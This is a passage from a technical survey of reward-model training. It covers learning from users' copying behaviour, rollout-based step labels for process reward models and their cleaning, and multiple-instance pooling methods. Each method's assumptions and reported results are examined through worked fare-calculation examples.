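The weights then serve as soft labels. If w is the total weight of the two "liked" groups, the preference loss is

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).

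The uncopied answer counts as good with weight 0.51 and as bad with weight 0.49. The propensity loss has the same form, but a replaces p, and w is replaced by the weight of the two "active" groups, which is 0.15 here. For a copied answer, both weights are 1. After each update, the method recalculates the weights from the new estimates. The developer doesn't need a class prior. The preference network becomes the reward model.

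### Telling preference from propensity

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the loss computed from users' true preferences. The proof assumes the probabilities of the four groups are correct. For an uncopied answer, those probabilities depend on the correct p and a, so the proof assumes much of what the method is supposed to learn.

The log determines only the product pa. If customers copy 18% of a certain kind of answer, the data are fitted perfectly by p = 0.6 and a = 0.3, by p = 0.3 and a = 0.6, and by p = 0.9 and a = 0.2. Training that reached any of these solutions would stay there. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.6, for example, each copied answer counts as good with weight 1 and each uncopied answer with weight 0.15. The average weight is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.15 = 0.30, so p doesn't change.

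Exchanging the preference and propensity networks also leaves the fit unchanged, because it only turns each loss into the other. A difference between the networks could break this symmetry, for example if the propensity network saw only the type of question. But according to the paper's appendix, both networks have hidden layers of 256 and 64 units on top of the same frozen language model, and nothing in that description determines which one learns preference. The outcome may depend on the random starting weights, or on the validation data if it contains true labels.

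A developer could resolve this with outside information. The rail company might ask a random sample of customers whether the answer helped, and make the question hard to skip. If 30% of those who saw a claim letter say yes, and customers copied 15% of the letters, the propensity for letters is about 0.5. Like the small set of clean labels in CleanRM, these replies would base the estimates partly on data from outside the log.

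### Results with simulated copying

The experiments used three datasets whose ratings were split at the median into good and bad labels. Wang and colleagues simulated the copying and tested the reward models on the true labels. The table gives R².

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers as negatives | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| PU risk without clipping | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
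| Non-negative PU risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix (a method for noisy labels) | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The PU risk made the largest difference on the first two datasets, and clipping helped a little on all three. ImplicitRM brought a further gain, which was clear on PKU-SafeRLHF and smaller on the other datasets.

These results provide little evidence about varying propensities. According to the appendix, the simulated user copies every good answer with the same probability, and the researchers then hide some of the copies at random. All good answers therefore have the same propensity, so a model trained with uncopied answers as negatives would rank the answers correctly, given enough data.

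R² penalises that baseline for the scale of its predictions, even when it ranks answers perfectly. If half the answers are good, the baseline separates them perfectly from the bad ones, and users copy half of the good ones, it predicts 0.5 for every good answer and 0 for every bad one. Its R² is then 0.5. If users copy only a tenth of the good answers, R² falls to −0.62, and if they copy nine tenths, it rises to 0.98. The reported results follow this pattern. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the baseline shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of good answers that users copied rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

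Two ablations are hard to interpret. One ruled out hidden positives, and the other stopped training the propensity network. One variant had an R² of 0.244, 0.446 and 0.685 on the three datasets and the other had 0.219, 0.395 and 0.646, but the labels are swapped between the paper's text and its table. Ruling out hidden positives also gives every uncopied answer zero weight as a good answer, which makes the preference loss identical to the baseline's. That variant should therefore have scored about 0.118 on HelpSteer, but both variants scored far higher. The variants must have differed from their description, so they are weak evidence that both parts of the method are necessary.

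Policies trained against the reward models provide better evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether Qwen's replies to harmful requests were safe. LaGAM is another method for learning from positive and unlabelled (PU) data.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers as negatives | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
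| LaGAM | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.837 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |

With Qwen3-4B as the policy, ImplicitRM raised the three scores from 0.908, 0.922 and 0.809 to 0.982, 0.987 and 0.897. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and in its standard form rescales their rewards, so a baseline whose rewards differed only in scale should have done almost as well. ImplicitRM therefore probably ranked some answers better than the baseline did. This could happen even with a constant propensity if the baseline had fitted the random pattern of missing copies.

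### Signals from real users

Real behaviour may carry much less information than simulated behaviour. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers recorded the mouse movements and gaze of people reading model responses. A reward model that used these signals and text features explained only about 5% of the variation in people's 1-to-5 ratings of single responses.

The ratings were part of the problem, because each person had a different standard and rarely changed the score within a session. When the researchers also asked how each response compared with the previous one, people preferred the current response 70% of the time. Copying is a deliberate act, so it is probably a clearer sign of approval than mouse or gaze data. Still, a company that wants to train on copying data should first use a few hundred rated answers to check how well copying predicts the rating,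 and whether it does so equally well for short answers and ready-made letters.

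## Step labels estimated by sampling continuations

A program can check whether a worked solution ends in the right answer, but that gives only one label for the whole solution. A process reward model scores each step and is usually trained on a label for each one. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, but such labels are expensive because the labellers must be able to follow the mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives step labels from the final-answer check.

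### How a step gets its label

Wang, Li and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, their method cuts the solution off after the step, and a language model called the completer writes several continuations, known as rollouts. A program then checks the final answer of each. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is "good" if at least one does.

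Suppose the rail assistant has to work out a fare. Four people travel at £30 each, two of them have railcards that take a third off, and the booking fee is £5, so the total is £105. One solution includes the correct step that each railcard ticket costs £20. The completer writes eight continuations from there, and three end in £105. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is "good" if one success is enough, but "bad" if the developer requires four. From the same correct step, a stronger completer might succeed all eight times, and one that is poor at arithmetic might never succeed.

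If the completer reaches the right answer with probability c, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c)^8. The table compares the rule that requires at least one success with a stricter one.

| Completer's chance of success (c) | Step marked good if 1 of 8 succeeds | Step marked good if 4 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.5% |
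| 0.30 | 94% | 19% |
| 0.80 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The lenient rule protects correct steps on difficult problems, but if the completer recovers from a wrong step in one attempt out of ten, the rule passes that step more than half the time. Sampling more continuations raises this rate, to 99.9% with 64.

Wang, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer, eight continuations per step and the lenient rule to label about 440,000 solutions. They acknowledge that the labels are noisy. Even so, training the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a reward after each step raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward model was trained on final answers alone.

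Labeling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations at eight per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that training requires only the position of the first wrong step, which OmegaPRM finds by binary search. If a continuation from the middle step succeeds, the search moves to the later half, otherwise to the earlier half. Four tests, or 32 continuations, are enough for ten steps. This works if the labels change from good to bad only once, which isn't guaranteed when the completer sometimes recovers from a mistake.

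### Wrong steps that pass and right steps that fail

Rollout labels can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the fare solution had stated that each railcard ticket costs £10, confusing the discount with the price. A capable completer may correct the mistake and reach £105, so the wrong step is labelled correct. The opposite error can occur when a weak completer starts from the correct £20 but adds up the fares incorrectly, so the correct step is labelled wrong.

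*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) gives examples of a reward model trained on rollout labels scoring a wrong step too high and a correct step too low. The model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, though 481 is 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number.

Both errors arise because the label depends partly on the completer's ability, which has no bearing on whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as the difference between a reward model, which should judge the current step, and a value model, which predicts future success. Sampling more continuations gives a better estimate of the completer's success rate, but that rate is still a measure of value. A stronger completer fails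 less often after a correct step, but it may also reach the right answer more often after a wrong one.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these errors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. They ran eight continuations per step with four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch and called its success rate self-confidence.

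Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions where self-confidence was low, which is expected if the completer was failing to reach the right answer from correct steps. Labels that placed it too late were concentrated on high-confidence questions for the stronger Qwen completer but were spread more evenly for the Llama completer. Labels were most often right on high-confidence questions, and the wrong labels there were usually within a few steps of the true first error, most often after it.

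### Rollouts, model judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of step labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with rollouts and again with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, and took the human labels from PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each of the three sets.

The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the model finds the first error in a wrong solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. The table also gives these two accuracies for the benchmark's olympiad problems. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer.

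| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | First error found (olympiad) | Correct solutions accepted (olympiad) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The model trained on rollout labels rejected more than half of the correct olympiad solutions, probably because its training data included correct steps that were labeled wrong when the completer could not finish the solution from them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it accepted 91.2% of correct solutions and had the highest F1 of the three, 74.0.

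The best-of-8 results are in the opposite order, which makes sense because rollout labels predict final answers and best-of-8 measures them. But the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the reward models. The comparison with human labels is also less controlled than the one between rollouts and the judge, because PRM800K contains different solutions.

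Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of them. A model trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The judge and the completer tend to fail for different reasons, so their agreement is better evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two similar completers would be.

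### Using the completer's success rate to clean its labels

Ding and colleagues tried to clean rollout labels without a larger judge. Their method, SCAN, first has the completer answer each training question 64 or 128 times and keeps the questions it usually gets right. If a solution reaches the right final answer, SCAN labels every step correct. It estimates labels step by step only for solutions with a wrong answer, which saves most of the computation.

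SCAN then softens the labels just before the predicted first error, because the true error is often one or two steps earlier. Suppose the completer answers a question correctly 75% of the time from scratch, and its success rates after each of the five steps of a wrong solution are 100%, 75%, 75%, 25% and 0%. Hard labelling marks the first four steps good. SCAN keeps the hard labels for steps 1 and 2, but for the next three it divides the success rate by 0.75 and caps the result at 1, which gives labels of 1, 1, 1, 0.33 and 0 for the five steps. If the mistake was in step 4, a label of 0.33 does less harm than the hard label of 1.

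The division accounts for the completer's weakness. If the completer succeeds half the time both from scratch and after a step, its success rates give no evidence that the step did harm, so SCAN labels the step 1.

On ProcessBench, these measures reduced the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen completer. If SCAN's selection of questions was part of this test, some of the reduction comes from leaving out questions where the completer is least reliable.

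A reward model trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' model trained on human labels. Adding 97,000 samples from two other completers raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues describe this as a gain of 39.2 points, measured against the untrained base model, which scored 19.9 when prompted to find errors, rather than against a reward model trained on uncleaned labels.

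Models with similar F1 scores can also make different errors. On olympiad problems, the better SCAN model found the first error in 44.2% of wrong solutions, more than the model trained on human labels, but it accepted only 47.8% of correct ones. So even after the labels were cleaned, the model still tended to reject correct steps on hard problems. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that SCAN, by design, never looks for mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer.

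SCAN can be combined with a judge. With 100,000 samples and a 32-billion-parameter judge, cleaning the rollout labels raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8. The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 1.5 million samples filtered by agreement with a judge, scored 73.5.

### Discounting continuations that correct the step

Xie and colleagues deal with the two errors separately. To stop wrong steps from passing, a 7-billion-parameter judge model checks each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly corrects the one being labelled. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure. In the fare example, a continuation that reaches £105 only after replacing the £10 ticket price with £20 would no longer support the £10 step. A continuation that avoids the mistake without mentioning it would still count as a success.

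The labels were tested against human ones from PRM800K. For solutions written by a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correction raised F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. After correction, accuracy was between 66.7% and 69.3% for all seven models that wrote solutions, so roughly three labels in ten were still wrong.

The second stage uses the reward model's own predictions to target the remaining label errors, especially correct steps whose continuations failed. A reward model trained on the corrected labels scores every step. If its score differs from the current label by more than a threshold, the score becomes the new label. For example, a step labelled 0 that the model scores at 0.8 gets a label of 0.8. Training then starts again on the revised labels. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds.

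The table shows the results for reward models trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The policy in the best-of-8 test had 14 billion parameters.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After iterative relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The advertised gain of up to 27 points is the difference between the first and last F1 scores. The baseline, the researchers' own reward model trained on uncorrected labels, is weak. Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained model scored 40.1, though with far more data. The final model scored below GPT-4o used as a judge (61.9) and the released Qwen reward model (73.5). In the best-of-8 test, the final model did about as well as taking the most common answer (75.8%), while the model trained on uncorrected labels did worse than having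 the policy answer once (72.7%).

Xie and colleagues justify the relabelling by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so a large disagreement probably means a wrong label. Their own accuracy figures don't support that premise. The relabelling helped on human-marked solutions. On olympiad problems, the share of first errors found rose from 12.6% to 35.8% over the two stages, while the share of correct solutions accepted stayed at about 60%. However, relabelling can confirm the model's own errors, as can the self-filtering methods described earlier.

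### When to keep the success rate as a soft label

A soft label preserves the difference between one success in eight and eight in eight, which the lenient hard label discards. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses soft labels throughout and tries to estimate them more efficiently. Its method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, starts with six continuations per step and groups them by length and by the probability the model assigned to them. It then samples more continuations for whichever group has the least certain success rate, up to 32 in total. Steps with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 continuations on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

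Even with more careful sampling, a success rate doesn't measure whether a step is correct. One step in their data, a proposal to use the Euclidean algorithm to find the greatest common factor of 1001 and 2431, is a sensible way to begin, but its label is 0.18. Statements of the final result tend to score above 0.8, partly because little can still go wrong.

Ma and colleagues argue that labels near 0.5 have less influence on training and so reflect uncertainty. But if the reward model predicts 0.9 for a step labelled 0.5, the loss still pulls the prediction down with a slope of 0.4. A success rate of 0.5 may also be well measured, as when 16 of 32 continuations succeed.

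Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels and found that they gave similar results on 3 million samples labelled with rollouts. When they kept only the 1.5 million samples on which the judge agreed, hard labels did substantially better. This is plausible because, once a judge has confirmed that a step is right, a soft label of 0.375 only reintroduces error from the weak completer. Ding and colleagues' results fit this too. Their reward model soon overfitted when all the labels were hard, and learned from too much noise when they were all soft. It did best when they softened only the labels for the two steps before the predicted error.

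Ma and colleagues did not train a version with hard labels, so their experiments don't settle the question. Their reward model usually picked better solutions than the alternatives they tested, but its training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, which they also used as tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their reward model scored 61.6% on MATH500, compared with 53.4% to 55.6% when trained with other reward models. Ding and colleagues measured 83.6% on MATH for the same Qwen model without such training, so either the training made the model worse or the test conditions were very different.

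### Agreement among labellers and on similar steps

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) combines several weak sources of step labels in biology, where expert labels are especially hard to get. A typical question is whether reducing the activity of one gene changes the expression of another. A 32-billion-parameter judge labels each step three times, with a different prompt each time, and rollouts from three smaller models provide three more labels. The final label is the majority vote of the six.

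The method then measures how far each label can be trusted. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six votes, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.86 for five against one and 0.75 for an even split. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps, with similarity measured by a text-embedding model and, in some versions, also by the similarity of the genes involved. It reflects whether the labellers agreed about the neighbours, not whether the neighbours have the same label. The method sorts the steps into four groups by whether each measure is high or low.

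Chan and colleagues trained reward models on different groups of steps and had each model pick one of eight solutions to each question about a type of cell absent from the training data. Training only on steps with high labeller agreement and a reliable neighbourhood used about 62% of the labels and gave an F1 of about 64% on the final answers, almost the same as training on all of them. Adding the steps on which the labellers disagreed but the neighbourhood was reliable improved the result, although training on those steps alone gave poor results.

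Another test used 100,000 of the 351,000 training solutions, selected so that the four groups were about equally common. F1 was about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for the full set. With solutions from a different policy, though, the full set did better, at 70.6% against 68.4% and 69.7% for two such selections. The method therefore mainly reduces the amount of training data. It doesn't reduce the labelling work in the same way, because all six labellers must mark a step before their agreement can be measured.

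Agreement among the labellers is also weaker evidence here than their number suggests, because three of the votes come from one judge and all the models belong to the Qwen family. On a yes-or-no question, a completer that guesses will be right about half the time regardless of the step, so rollouts reveal less than they do in mathematics. The theoretical guarantee assumes that neighbouring steps are either all right or all wrong, but two steps that differ only in whether a gene raises or lowers expression can be close neighbours. Chan and colleagues had no expert step labels, so their tests measure how well the reward models select final answers, not how many of the retained step labels are correct.

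## Learning rewards for parts from labels on wholes

Estimating step labels from sampled continuations takes a lot of compute, and the labels depend on how capable the completer is. A developer can instead train on the final-answer check alone, if the training procedure can identify which part of a wrong solution caused the error. Multi-instance learning is one way to identify that part.

The standard assumption in multiple-instance learning is that a bag (the labelled whole) is positive if and only if at least one of its instances (the parts) is positive. If positive is 1 and negative is 0, the bag's label is the maximum of its instances' labels. A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, but a positive label doesn't identify which instances are positive.

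### Solutions as bags of prefixes

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply this assumption to process reward models. The bag is a whole solution, and "positive" means "contains an error". The instances are the solution's prefixes (the first step, the first two steps, and so on).

In the fare problem from the previous section, the correct total is £105. Suppose a solution's first step correctly puts the two full-price tickets at £60, but its second step prices each railcard ticket at £10 instead of £20. The third step adds £60 and £20 to get £80, and the fourth adds the booking fee to get £85. The arithmetic in the last two steps is right, but both build on the mistake, so it is unclear whether to call them correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for labelling only the position of the first error.

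Labelling prefixes avoids the ambiguity. The first prefix has no errors and the other three contain an error, so the four labels are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The first 1 marks the first wrong step, which reward models have to find in ProcessBench.

Jia and colleagues' method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), adds a small classifier to a language model. After each step, the classifier estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A pooling function combines these estimates into one probability that the whole solution is wrong. The ordinary classification loss then compares this probability with the result of the answer check.

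### Why taking the maximum fails

Since the bag's label is the maximum of the instance labels, the obvious pooling function is the maximum of the estimates. Jia and colleagues tried it first, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose early in training and then collapsed. The model had turned into an outcome reward model, and its average error probability on 1,024 wrong solutions stayed near zero until the last step, where it rose sharply.

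This happened because the prefixes are nested. The last one contains the whole solution, including the final answer, so the model can predict the bag's label from that prefix alone. For the wrong fare solution, estimates of 0, 0, 0 and 1 have the same maximum as the true labels 0, 1, 1 and 1. Both sequences give zero loss, so the loss doesn't train the model to find the railcard mistake.

### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

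LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours high estimates. If p_t is the error probability of prefix t, the pooled value is

Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α).

The temperature α controls how much weight the highest estimate gets in the average. The pooled value approaches the maximum as α approaches zero and the plain mean as α grows.

Suppose a three-step solution has error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. At α = 0.5, the weights are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69, and the pooled value is 0.67, between the mean of 0.40 and the maximum of 0.90. The pooled value would be 0.87 at α = 0.2 and 0.54 at α = 1.

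Every prefix now has some weight, so the loss depends on all the estimates. The table shows the loss on the wrong fare solution for three sets of estimates.

| Estimates for the four prefixes | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (all) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

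Higher temperatures train the model more strongly to flag the prefixes before the last one. However, the loss is then lowest when the model also flags the first prefix, even though that prefix is correct. Only solutions that begin the same way and end correctly can train the model not to flag it.

In training, LCA treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, a technique called stop-gradient. Otherwise, raising an estimate would also raise its weight, which would reinforce the model's first guess about where the error lies. If the answer in the three-step example is wrong, training pushes the pooled value up. The full gradient with respect to the three estimates is −0.02, 0.01 and 1.01, so training would raise almost only the third estimate and slightly lower the first. With stop-gradient, the gradient equals the weights, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69, so all three estimates rise,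 and the model may still learn that the error is in the second step if it is there.

### What the consistency theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the reward model with the lowest expected loss labels every prefix correctly, except prefixes that practically never occur. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that every bag's label follows the standard assumption. It also requires a constant M such that, for any set of error-free prefixes, the solutions containing one of them are wrong at most M times as often as they are right.

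In the fare problem, this means that the model that wrote the solutions must sometimes finish correctly after any correct beginning. If it never finished correctly after one of them, the training data would not distinguish that beginning from a mistake. Rollouts estimate the success rate after a correct beginning. LCA never measures this rate, but the theorem still depends on it.

The proof gives an explicit condition for a sufficient α. For solutions of up to ten steps, this condition requires α to be below about 0.10 if correct prefixes lead to nine wrong solutions for each right one (M = 9), and below about 0.02 if M = 99. At such temperatures, the loss hardly distinguishes the correct labels from the degenerate ones. In the four-step example, flagging only the last prefix raises the loss by only 0.0001 at α = 0.1. The theorem concerns the lowest possible loss, which a real training run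 may never reach. Jia and colleagues note this limitation when discussing stop-gradient.

They used α = 1 in their main experiments, although the proof never holds for α above 0.5. At α = 1, no prefix can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so the pooling is close to plain averaging. Suppose the error comes in the last of four steps and the model currently labels every prefix correctly. Training then starts to raise the error probabilities of the three correct prefixes if more than about 40% of the solutions that begin with them go wrong. On hard questions, the score of a correct prefix will therefore partly reflect how often the writer fails later. Rollout labels have the same fault, which LCA was meant to avoid.

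### Error location and answer selection

The main experiments used the Math-Shepherd solutions with their step labels removed. The table compares LCA with methods trained on the same or comparable data. The F1 scores are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench. The last column is the average accuracy on MATH-500 when the Qwen-based reward model picks one solution from 8, 32 or 64 written by each of three generators. PQM, which learns to rank steps, needs an estimate of where the first error is.

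| Method | F1, Llama-3.2-3B | F1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | – | 50.2% |
| Rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Implicit rewards | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2% |

LCA had the highest average in every column without using rollouts. But its lead over PQM with the Qwen model was small, and PQM did better on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. On olympiad problems, the Qwen-based LCA model found the first error in only 15.4% of wrong solutions and accepted 86.1% of correct ones. LCA's one-point lead over SCAN in selecting answers is also small for a test with 500 questions.

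All these F1 scores are low. SCAN scored 29.1 here, compared with 56.8 in Ding and colleagues' own experiments, which used different data and a different completer. The LCA model's 40.2 is about what Zhang and colleagues obtained from rollout labels, and well below the 56.5 they obtained from human step labels.

To compare pooling functions, Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained an error according to the human annotators. The training labels showed only whether a solution contained an error, not where. Softmax-weighted-sum pooling at α = 0.2 gave an average F1 of 64.3, close to that of a model trained on all the step labels. Without stop-gradient, the average F1 was 62.5.

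The alternatives all scored lower. One is the plain mean of the estimates. Another, embedding pooling, averages the network's internal representations of the prefixes and classifies the average, so it never has to score individual prefixes during training. Attention pooling learns the weights for that average and can put all the weight on the last prefix. Conjunctive pooling learns separate weights and error probabilities, then multiplies them.

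The 64.3 is encouraging, but a developer could not get such labels by checking answers, because somebody had to read the reasoning to decide whether it contained an error. The labels for a test on questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics, also came from existing step annotations. LCA reached an F1 of 46.0 on that test, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on the annotations themselves.

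The best temperature was 0.03 in that test, 0.2 on PRM800K and 1 on the Math-Shepherd data. In the Math-Shepherd setting, raising α lowered F1 on the easy GSM8K problems and raised it on the two hardest sets. Jia and colleagues explain that more even weights make the model flag more prefixes, which helps where errors are common and hurts where they are rare. They chose each temperature using step labels, which came from the MATH part of ProcessBench in the main experiments, so a developer would still need a small set of labelled steps to tune the method.

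### Averages, products and sums

Other methods also learn step scores from final answers but combine the scores differently. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* treats the quality of each step as a hidden variable and combines the step scores with a function that emphasises low scores, such as the geometric mean. Its code, in kingsleykimm's repository *discriminative_prms*, includes the minimum, a soft minimum and the product as options for this function.

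The table applies several functions to error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. For the product and the geometric mean, it uses the probabilities that each part is correct (0.9, 0.8 and 0.1) and subtracts the result from 1. The last column shows how each function divides the upward push among the three error probabilities when the answer is wrong.

| Pooling function | Pooled error probability | Share of the push |
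|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Mean | 0.40 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 14%, 17%, 69% |
| Product | 0.93 | 9%, 10%, 81% |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 9%, 10%, 81% |

The product and the geometric mean divide the training update among the steps in the same way but respond differently to length. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a product of 0.60, so a long correct solution looks doubtful. Their geometric mean is 0.95. But if nine of ten steps are certainly correct and the other has only a 1% chance, the geometric mean is still 0.63, far too high for a solution that is almost certainly wrong. Training on the wrong answer then lowers the scores of the nine good steps as well.

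In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add the step rewards instead. They define an answer's reward as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as in DPO, and train it on labels for whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum over tokens. A step's reward is the sum over its own tokens. If four steps have rewards of 1.2, 0.8, −2.5 and 0.1, the answer's reward is −0.4, and with the cross-entropy loss its predicted chance of being correct is σ(−0.4), or 0.40.

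A wrong answer lowers each of these step rewards equally, but right solutions raise the rewards of any correct steps they share with it. The railcard mistake rarely appears in right solutions, so its reward should still end up lower. Jia and colleagues therefore go too far in objecting that this training cannot separate the mistake from the correct steps around it, though the separation does depend on having varied solutions to similar problems.

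Yuan and colleagues report that their model outperformed a baseline like Math-Shepherd on MATH with less than 1/38 of the training data, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, implicit rewards were better than rollout labels at locating errors but worse at choosing answers, where they did slightly worse than simply taking the most common answer. Implicit rewards also require probabilities from two language models at scoring time, whereas LCA needs only one model.

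The label can also be a preference between complete answers. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* describes Q-RM, which learns a reward for each token from such preferences. Depending on the reinforcement learning algorithm, policies trained with Q-RM scored 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher on mathematical reasoning than policies trained with an outcome reward model.

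### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer check's label violates the standard assumption when a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer. The check labels the bag error-free even though at least one prefix contains an error. Jia and colleagues acknowledge such cases but do not measure how often they occur.

The share of right answers that rest on wrong reasoning should rise with difficulty. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 70 of 100 attempts at easy questions, and one in ten of the flawed attempts reaches the right answer by luck. Then 3 of the 73 right answers, or 4%, rest on wrong reasoning. If only 20 of 100 attempts at hard questions are sound, and flawed attempts succeed equally often, the share is 8 of 28, or 29%. If the hard questions are yes-or-no, flawed attempts are right about half the time, and the share is about 40 of 60, or 67%. A developer can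 estimate the actual share by reading a sample of solutions with right answers.

When a bag that contains an error is mislabelled "correct", training lowers the estimated error probability of every prefix in it, most of all for the prefix that the model had correctly flagged. In the example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a "correct" label pushes the third estimate down about twice as hard as a "wrong" label would push it up.

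To test the effect, Jia and colleagues replaced some of the correct PRM800K solutions with solutions that contained errors, but kept the label "correct".

| Share of correct solutions replaced | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

The damage is small, and most of it appears at the lowest noise rate. But the replacements were ordinary flawed solutions, which probably contained many different kinds of error. Real lucky solutions are more alike, because they tend to share the mistakes that seldom affect the answer, such as skipping a case or wrongly treating 481 as prime where this doesn't change the answer. If four out of five solutions with a certain mistake reach the correct answer, most of their labels train the model to treat the mistake as harmless, and more such data will not change that. This test does not cover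 noise that depends on a solution's content in this way.

One possible remedy is to apply forward correction to the pooled probability. If a solution with an error reaches the right answer with probability λ, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − λ) times the pooled error probability. With λ = 0.1 and a pooled error probability of 0.95, the loss on a right answer falls from 3.00 to 1.93, so a lucky solution harms training less. Jia and colleagues leave the use of such noisy-label methods to future work.

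*FreePRM* (2025) derives provisional step labels from the final outcome and adds a third category, a buffer, for steps whose correctness the outcome does not determine. A model could meet the training objective by putting everything in the buffer, so the method randomizes the buffer's role during training. It also supervises the last step more strongly, because that step is the most closely related to the outcome.

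Solutions in which the model corrects itself violate the assumption more clearly. If the fare solution first used £10 and later replaced it with £20, an early prefix would contain an error that the finished solution corrects. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted steps from each prefix before scoring it, but they did not test this. Self-correction may be a bigger problem than lucky answers for models that reason at length, because they often revise their work.

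### Rewards that depend on what came before

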